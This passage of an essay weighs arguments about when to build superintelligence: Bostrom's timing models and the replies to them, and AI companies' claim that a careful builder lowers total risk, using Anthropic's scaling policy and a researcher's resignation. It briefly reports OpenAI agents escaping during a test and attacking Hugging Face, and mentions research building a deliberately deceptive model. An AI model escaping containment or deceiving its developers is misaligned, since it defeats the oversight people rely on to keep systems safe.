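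The best date depends on how the safety gained from one more year of waiting compares with the deaths during that year. At the start, a year's delay lowers the risk by five percentage points, while about 2.5 percent of people die. After nine or ten years, the risk is down to 19 percent and another year would lower it by only about two points, a gain that the deaths during that year would cancel out.

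The model's best launch date depends heavily on the starting risk and the speed of safety research. If the risk still falls by a tenth each year but starts at 5 percent, it is best to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 20 percent it is best to wait eight months, and with 80 percent almost 14 years. Very fast research shortens the best wait because the safety work is soon finished, and very slow research can shorten it because waiting reduces the risk very little. If safety never improves, launching at once is best in the model even at a risk of 95 percent, because that is below the 97 percent limit.

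These waiting times also apply only if someone can make everyone wait. A company whose rivals will launch next year cannot bring about a nine-year delay, though a group of governments might be able to.

### Distant centuries and the fear of losing

Nearly all the expected years in the table lie centuries ahead. Many people care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, the middle of Bostrom's three rates, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

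Discounting has a smaller effect on the best wait in the illustration, lengthening it from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If Bostrom also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, as well as longer, the best wait falls to 6.7 years, because people who discount the future want the better life to start sooner.

Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. He accounts for this risk aversion by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. With that estimate, a person would accept the coin toss only if heads multiplied their remaining years by at least 2.5. This adjustment lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

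Bostrom concludes that these adjustments do not overturn his basic result. That is fair if safety research moves quickly. With a starting risk of 50 percent that halves every year, the best wait is between three and four years in all four versions of the model. But if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, launching immediately is best in the basic version and the version with a better life, while the best wait is about four years in the version with risk aversion and 29 years in the version with discounting. Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall, so this disagreement is a serious weakness in any practical use of the model.

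The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. By the formula from the illustration, somebody with ten years left would do best with a launch in about four months, while somebody with 60 years left would do best with one in nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that a society which gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore launch earlier. He considers the opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later launch. He rejects it, arguing that people value extra years less in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

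### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The simple timing model assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's fuller model has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that moment and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can examine the real system and use it in their work.

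He assumes that the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months of Phase 2, at 25 percent a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that, so the first 16 months cut the risk almost in half. A short pause during those months is therefore worth more than a pause of the same length earlier or later. In one scenario AGI arrives in five years, and safety improves by 10 percent a year until then. The best pause is under four months if the risk today is 20 percent, and about 16 months if it is 50 percent.

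Bostrom also considers what would happen if the decision-maker could shorten Phase 1. In the same scenario, with a risk of 20 percent today, it would be best to reach AGI immediately, pause for 16 months and then launch. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But with a risk of 80 percent today, speeding up Phase 1 brings no benefit, and the best launch date is three years after AGI would have arrived anyway.

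The advice to hurry first and pause afterwards depends on the assumed burst of progress. Bostrom gives a sensible reason to expect one but does not measure its size. He also assumes in his model that a finished system cannot cause the catastrophe until somebody launches it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test, so a powerful system can also be dangerous while researchers are examining it. Bostrom allows for some extra danger during this period by doubling the ordinary death rate, which makes the best pauses somewhat shorter.

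A further version adds safety tests. The decision-maker does not know the true risk, which could be from 1 to 99 percent, and runs a new test each time researchers have reduced it by a fifth. A riskier system is more likely to fail a test. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing delays the average launch by a year and a half and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

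Bostrom is much more doubtful about pauses in practice than in his equations, and lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later calls to pause. It might push the work into military programmes or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or need so much surveillance to enforce that it leads towards totalitarian rule.

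Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he admits that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A worldwide ban could close those exemptions but would be the hardest to end. He also sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

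One reader objected that many items on the list describe pauses that fail, and so give no reason to reject a pause that works. That is true, but a government cannot know in advance whether its pause will work. Bostrom does not estimate how likely each failure is or how much harm it would do, and he says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

### Counting only people who exist

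All of Bostrom's models count only people who are alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, which also counts people who might live later, extinction is far worse because it removes every future generation. Bostrom showed in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He left that view out of the new paper, for future work that he says "might never get done".

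Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, attacked this choice in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared it to asking what somebody should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing other people to stay alive. He also argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The choice between now and never does imply that a generation with 40 years left should take any chance of 1,400 years that is better than about 3 percent.

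Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics. It might be part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it useful to study one part at a time, as philosophers often do. He added that governments take little account of people who might live thousands of years from now, so the impersonal view is even further from how they make decisions.

Habryka answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He also distinguished caring less about future people from not caring whether there are any. He is confident that almost any politician would call it a terrible catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. A view that counts only the welfare of people now alive implies that nothing would be lost in that case.

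Another commenter defended Bostrom's approach by pointing to people's behavior. Birth rates are falling, and voters have put cheap fuel ahead of the climate. The commenter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is reasonable evidence that most people put themselves and their families well ahead of distant generations, but weaker evidence that they give those generations no weight at all.

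Giving future generations even a small weight changes the results. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic timing model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. People now alive could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. The delay grew by at least four years in every case in the model. The argument for launching almost immediately therefore depends on giving future people no weight or almost none.

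The same reader raised a harder problem. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also represent the share of humanity that would die. On that reading, in the choice between now and never, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer them to the risk of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

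Bostrom replied that the now-or-never model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. He also said that killing people chosen by lot may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that a lottery leaves survivors and victims very unequal. These are good answers, but they rely on moral considerations that his models leave out. Premise (3) of the shared argument, about endangering people who have not agreed, therefore needs a defence that calculations of life expectancy cannot provide.

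Habryka also complained that the paper moves from "if you hold this view" to plain assertion. He has a point, since the abstract begins by stating that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette" and doesn't mention whose interests the paper counts until the next sentence. The working paper also calls it "clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the forum version calls it "plausible".

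### What people would choose for themselves

Bostrom's person-affecting analysis mostly counts how long and how well living people live, though a person-affecting view can count everything they care about. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected on LessWrong that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. In the surgery comparison, he said, leaving out these wishes amounts to letting a social planner decide on the operation without asking what the patient wants.

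Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. He also argued that people's concern for their relatives largely balances out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

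In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that the gap between the model and people's real preferences is enormous. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He thinks they would most likely dismiss the question rudely rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. A defender could say that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the risk if they thought it through. Häggström calls that paternalism, and finds it unacceptable when it may mean a 95 percent chance that everyone dies.

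Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the opposite prediction. He believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already take small risks every day for much smaller pleasures. Neither writer offers a survey, and the two predictions are partly compatible, since a person could accept a 1 percent risk and refuse a 20 percent one. The wording of a survey would also affect the answers, because people's choices depend strongly on whether an outcome sounds like a gain or a loss. Without better evidence, Bostrom's comparison depends heavily on his risk-aversion estimate, which comes from research on ordinary health decisions and may not apply to a gamble that could kill a person's whole family and end their society.

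Häggström and Kulveit also worry that people will use the paper to support conclusions it does not establish. Bostrom can say he was only exploring one ethical view, while readers remember the surgery comparison and a general sense that speed is good. Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. On the forum, Bostrom conceded that people may well quote the paper this way, and said he has no particular talent for staying "on message".

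### Longer lives without superintelligence

The "build it or die anyway" argument also depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can greatly extend human life. If ordinary medicine could do it, fewer people would die during the wait. If better treatments doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years and the other numbers in the illustration stayed the same, the best wait would rise from 9.4 to about 15 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 10 percent.

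Bostrom discusses this possibility, writing that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live that long. The prospect of the breakthrough would make waiting safer even before it arrived. He also models an extreme case in which the death rate drops to its post-superintelligence level as soon as AGI exists. With AGI available immediately, a starting risk of 50 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the best pause grows from 16 months to about six years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it is about 15 years.

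His critics reply that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that he tests many assumptions about the pace of safety research but only briefly discusses the alternative that would change his conclusions most. Another called the framing a "terribly false dichotomy", arguing that more limited AI could bring ambitious benefits and help people make wiser decisions about what to build next. Others mentioned cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

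Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to delay superintelligence. He thinks there is a fair chance that existing preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone uses them. Anti-ageing medicine would be easier to spread, although its progress so far has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He also points out that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill people during a long wait. If people could become safe both individually and collectively, he says, the interests of those now alive would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

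This reply gives no probabilities, so the dispute remains open. But it shows that the two options in "build it or die anyway" are not fixed. Research into anti-ageing medicine could make waiting a better option, and a government that wants to save the people now dying could fund that research whatever it decides about superintelligence.

### Others who argue for speed

The economist Charles Jones has also weighed extinction against longer lives. In his 2024 model, which Bostrom cites, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. It becomes much larger if AI also reduces mortality, because extra consumption may lose its value long before extra years of life do.

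Decker goes further than Bostrom. He describes extinction as a mere reshuffling of deaths that would happen anyway, and argues that death cannot matter to people once they are dead. If the only choice were between stopping AI entirely and developing AGI at a substantial risk of extinction, he would develop it. His argument keeps the two options that Bostrom's later models give up. It would also excuse a war or a plague that killed everyone tomorrow, since everyone will die eventually. Decker does say that the prospect of death harms the living and that some amount of safety is worthwhile, but he does not work out how much.

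On LessWrong, a commenter who supports faster development argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another replied that slowing research withholds a benefit, which is different from causing harm. A patient can sue the factory that gave them cancer, but not the scientist who retired before finding the cure. The first commenter answered that a government that forcibly stops the research is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Unlike Bostrom, this commenter said the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

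## If we do not build it, someone worse will: the companies' argument

Bostrom's models ask when humanity should launch superintelligence, as if one decision-maker could set the date. No AI company can do that. Companies usually rely instead on the replacement argument, which assumes that somebody will build the technology and asks whether the world is safer with one more careful builder. It has four premises:

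1. Others will build advanced AI whether or not this company does.
2. The risk depends on who builds it, and this company would build it more safely than they would.
3. Joining does not add more risk than it removes.
4. If joining lowers the total risk, it is permissible.

The first three claims are forecasts, which better information could in principle settle, but the last is a moral principle. It needs its own defence, because it would also excuse a nerve gas manufacturer that took more care than its competitors.

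Someone can accept the whole argument and still regret that anybody is building superintelligence. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, comes close to this view. Miles thinks Anthropic is in a good position to work on safety, but he would prefer that nobody was moving towards superintelligence.

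Amodei set out his version of the argument in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls it reckless to build AI too fast, but he thinks not building it would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. He describes Anthropic's course as a middle way, in which a company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and gets its competitors to compete on safety too.

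This argument includes more than two options, but it still links "not building" to only a few possible results. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and the benefits would still arrive. Authoritarian powers would take the lead only if most developers in democratic countries stopped and those powers did not. His warning is therefore a better argument against a one-sided halt by democracies than against one company's decision to stay out.

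In the later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of the dice. So, he writes, "the question was not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He concluded that a careful company could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

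Amodei is right that the risk is not fixed, and his critics sometimes write as if it were. But a company that can build AI well must still show that doing so is better than not building it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is a weak safeguard, because a company could carry on even if it thought safety was possible but unlikely.

### Companies founded out of distrust

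Founders have used the replacement argument to justify starting several AI companies in succession. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he and Altman founded with others in December 2015.

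Distrust of OpenAI led seven of its former employees to found Anthropic in 2021. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including the way it released and sold its models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that they wanted a company that put safety first from the beginning. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, founded xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and promised to shield its work from commercial pressure.

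Each founder could point to a real rival, but none of the new companies replaced the one its founders distrusted. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all went on to build frontier models in competition with one another. This history makes it harder to believe that starting another company adds little risk. It does not prove the founders wrong, because the older companies might have moved just as fast without them.

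The baseline for this argument also changes as companies act on it. Anthropic's founders compared joining the race with staying out of it when OpenAI already existed, and OpenAI existed partly because its founders had made the same comparison about Google. If OpenAI raised the risk, the public may be in more danger than if nobody had used the argument, even if Anthropic was right to join.

### When a careful newcomer lowers the risk

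An invented example makes the third premise easier to examine. Suppose that without the newcomer, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. The newcomer has a 30 percent chance of winning the race to superintelligence, and if it wins, its greater care cuts the risk to 10 percent. But its arrival also makes the race more intense. Rivals hurry, investors put in more money, and everybody has less time for safety, which adds *k* percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The total risk is then

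0.3 × (10 + *k*) + 0.7 × (20 + *k*) = 17 + *k* percent.

Joining reduces the total risk only if *k* is below 3. If *k* is 1, the total risk falls from 20 to 18 percent. But the newcomer now has a 3.3 percent chance (0.3 × 11) of causing the catastrophe itself, compared with zero if it stayed out. Its rivals account for the remaining 14.7 percent.

The limit on *k* depends on how likely the newcomer is to win, how much safer it really is, and whether its rivals learn anything from it:

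| Assumption | Joining helps if *k* is below |
|---|---|
| Original example | 3 points |
| The newcomer wins only 10% of the time | 1 point |
| The newcomer's own risk is 18%, not 10% | 0.6 points |
| The rivals' risk was only 12% to begin with | 0.6 points |
| Rivals copy its safety measures and cut their own risk by 4 points | 5.8 points |

The last row is closest to what Amodei says he is trying to do. He calls it a "race to the top", and insists that this does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Anthropic publishes its safety methods, sets an example and makes careful practices attractive to staff and customers, so that other companies adopt them. In the numerical example, this helps in the 70 percent of cases where the newcomer loses, so a small improvement among rivals can outweigh a good deal of extra haste.

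Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. In terms of the example, a company cannot easily have both a large influence and a small *k*. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the trade-off has been worthwhile, though he acknowledges that the company has made many mistakes.

Nobody has measured *k*, but there are reasons to think it has grown. A small company training modest models in 2021 put less pressure on its rivals than a market leader does now. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic, in its filing to go public, told investors of a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps build the next. Claude reportedly made over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Amodei says progress has sped up since the summer mainly because AI is playing a growing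 part in building AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

A company that already exists faces a different decision from one that is about to start. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its engineers would probably go to competitors and its published methods would remain in use, so closing would not undo the haste it has already caused. Staying in the race to build advanced AI may be justified even if joining it was not, but the company would still need to weigh the haste it will cause from now on.

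### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*.

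Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. His short time in pretraining does not make him an authority on Anthropic's safety work, but his main objection does not depend on inside knowledge. He wrote that trying to "speedrun" alignment, meaning to solve it as fast as possible while the race goes on, should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

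This sets a higher standard of proof than the replacement argument does. On a simple comparison of risks, a company that sees a 70 percent chance that no better path exists might well go ahead, but by Coxon's standard it should not. Part of his reason is that a decision to enter the "endgame" should not come from "a private company's Slack". The people who estimate the odds have a stake in the answer, the rest of humanity would share the consequences, and nobody could reverse a mistake.

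A defender can ask why building should require extraordinary confidence when stopping does not. If Anthropic stopped and a careless rival took its customers and staff, people would still bear that risk without having been asked. This is a fair reply if we compare only outcomes. To answer it, Coxon's side has to argue that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one, or that companies tend to underrate the alternatives to their own plans.

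Some evidence supports the second point. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it might cut corners under pressure. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic may overestimate how dangerous the world would be without it. In the example, lowering the rivals' risk from 20 to 12 percent reduces the acceptable *k* from 3 points to 0.6. But one former employee's impression is weak evidence, and rivals have since given Anthropic reasons to worry about them.

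Coxon believed a better path existed. He was optimistic about coordination and thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American companies to agree on the pace of development. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Hubinger also wrote in his reply that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one, The Next Web reports. The replacement argument depends on the careful company being much safer than its rivals. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, taking care may help only a little, as in the row of the table where the newcomer's own risk is 18 percent. A careful company without a plan could still be quicker to notice that its system was dangerous and more willing to stop, so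 much depends on whether it would stop.

Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei had called for pacing in an essay on 12 September, and said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. The blogger concludes that the real dispute is over who stays in control, and that Amodei had simply restated the belief that made Coxon leave.

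That is a little unfair to Amodei. Under his plan, governments would bind every frontier company, including his own, and in November he proposed laws to limit how far AI can speed up its own development. A person who only wanted to keep control would probably not ask for that. Until such laws pass, however, Anthropic decides for itself how fast to go. The company's official response to Coxon was that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This may well be true, but a company can have stronger safeguards than its competitors and still act irresponsibly, and Coxon had said that neither of the two companies he worked for was acting responsibly.

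### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment.

The policy's reason is the replacement argument applied to pausing. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety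 restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) adds three practical difficulties in its announcement of the new version. The old policy relied on tests to show when a model had become dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. For biological weapons, the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. Politicians in Washington had also turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has said that its highest standard for protecting models from theft is not currently possible.

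Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy and describes it more enthusiastically than the official text does. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a dangerous threshold, because the company might have to stop work if they declared that it had. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

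Karnofsky also rejects the idea that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would prefer a joint pause to a race but nobody dares to go first. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a leader's pause as an opportunity. If so, setting an example would achieve little. He adds that he would not want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like a real alternative. He thinks a unilateral pause to raise the alarm might someday be the best option, but he objects to promising one in advance.

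The new policy still includes some conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model able to speed up AI research dramatically, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

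Anthropic also has rules for using the replacement argument. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish its analysis of those rivals and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board, must approve the report. These rules at least make the company write down its reasoning. But Anthropic still makes the comparison itself, and outsiders know less than it does about the models.

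Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at first disliked this change but later partly accepted it. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise that the company would break, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

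They still see a loss, because a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. Karnofsky expects that people would instead treat a pause as a false alarm if the evidence were ambiguous, though neither prediction has much support.

Other critics were angrier because they had believed the promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz subtitled his response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "A Matter of Trust".

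The change exposes a weakness in the replacement argument. A careful company is worth having only if it stays careful when care puts it at a disadvantage. But if a precaution slows it down and its rivals don't take it, the argument that justified joining is also an argument for dropping the precaution. A company that followed this reasoning consistently would differ from its rivals only where the difference put it at little disadvantage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

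Anthropic has not gone that far, and pausing may harm a company less than the argument implies. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Karnofsky had written in February that he did not expect a voluntary policy to make any frontier company pause or slow down significantly. A brief pause after a serious incident does not contradict him, but it shows that a leading company can stop some of its work without immediately losing its place.

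### The case that a careful company makes everyone safer

Anthropic's best defence is that it has already improved safety beyond its own models, through research, through its influence on competitors and through the law.

Anthropic has long held that good safety research requires advanced models. When Vox visited in 2023, Hubinger was planning to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Amodei argues that models were then too weak to reveal much about alignment, and compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for such work.

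This supports giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but the researchers may not need to work for a company that builds them. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack from outside, and Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. A defender of the companies' argument can answer that outsiders get access only by invitation and cannot change how a company trains its next model. Both points are true, although a law could require companies to give outsiders access.

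The evidence of influence on competitors is better. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done the same. When Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, Altman soon replied that OpenAI would follow, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Amodei also says that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He finds that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

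Lawmakers borrowed from the policies too. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all require developers of frontier AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy, and Williams and Freund agree that the rules built on the companies' frameworks.

Not all of the credit belongs to Anthropic. Karnofsky writes that he and METR developed the basic idea of such policies in 2023 and pitched it to companies, so other companies might have adopted it even if Anthropic had not existed. He also says that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Regulators find it much easier to require what companies already do, which makes a careful company useful to them but also lets the industry determine how strict the requirements are.

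In October 2026 Amodei defended his company's record in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including deals for \$500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered by listing choices that had cost the company money. Anthropic had its first Mythos models, which are strong at finding and exploiting security flaws, in February, but did not release them generally until June, and used the time to let selected partners repair their software. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to annoy biologists, and competitors advertise looser ones. It also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China.

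These are good reasons to think Anthropic is more careful than a company interested only in profit. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real, though he thinks circumstances forced the company to make several of them. The list is less useful for judging whether Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk, because it leaves out what competitors did in response.

The companies' safety record is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led on risk assessment and Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. Since 2024, several companies, including Anthropic, have reversed their bans on military uses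 of their models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), published the same month as the index, described an industry moving backwards.

If the index is roughly right, Anthropic has the least influence over the companies that matter most to the replacement argument. The companies that copy its practices mostly had some interest in safety already. A company that ignores its example is as dangerous as before, and may hurry more because it has another strong competitor.

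Influence can also work in the wrong direction. Liron Shapira, Miles's opponent in the debate, said of Anthropic that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". He accepted that its employees are sincerely worried, but complained that their sincerity makes the industry look more responsible than it is. If he is right, this effect would add to *k* in a way that no safety index could detect.

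### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement criticizing the company. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the Center said that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that humans could lose control of such systems and that a few people could gain too much power. The Center also accused Anthropic of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its interests, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

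The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. According to Exame, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, argued that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while weakening earlier commitments. The physicist Max Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting of it to investors as a competitive advantage.

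Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but Amodei had already answered several of the charges in his reply to Calvin. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. The centre also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of the California law than the one that passed. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic fought for some provisions and against others.

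The statement and the replacement argument are partly about different things. "Not safe" is a judgement about Anthropic on its own, while the argument compares Anthropic with whoever would take its place. Anthropic could fail any reasonable standard of safety and still be safer than its rivals. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation demands. The charges about broken commitments and lobbying are stronger objections to the argument. If accurate, they weaken the claims that Anthropic would remain careful under pressure and that it is helping to bring in rules that would bind everyone.

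The company's warnings cannot settle the matter either. Experts told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk helps Anthropic and OpenAI shape regulation and appeal to investors before the companies sell shares, the Los Angeles Times reported. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that it has called for regulation for several years. Mixed motives do not make an argument false, but they are a reason to have someone else check the forecasts.

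### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

Even if the forecasts are correct and the newcomer lowers the total risk, in the example it still has a 3.3 percent chance of causing the catastrophe itself. Philosophers have long debated whether a person may do something harmful because someone else would otherwise do it, often with weapons research in mind.

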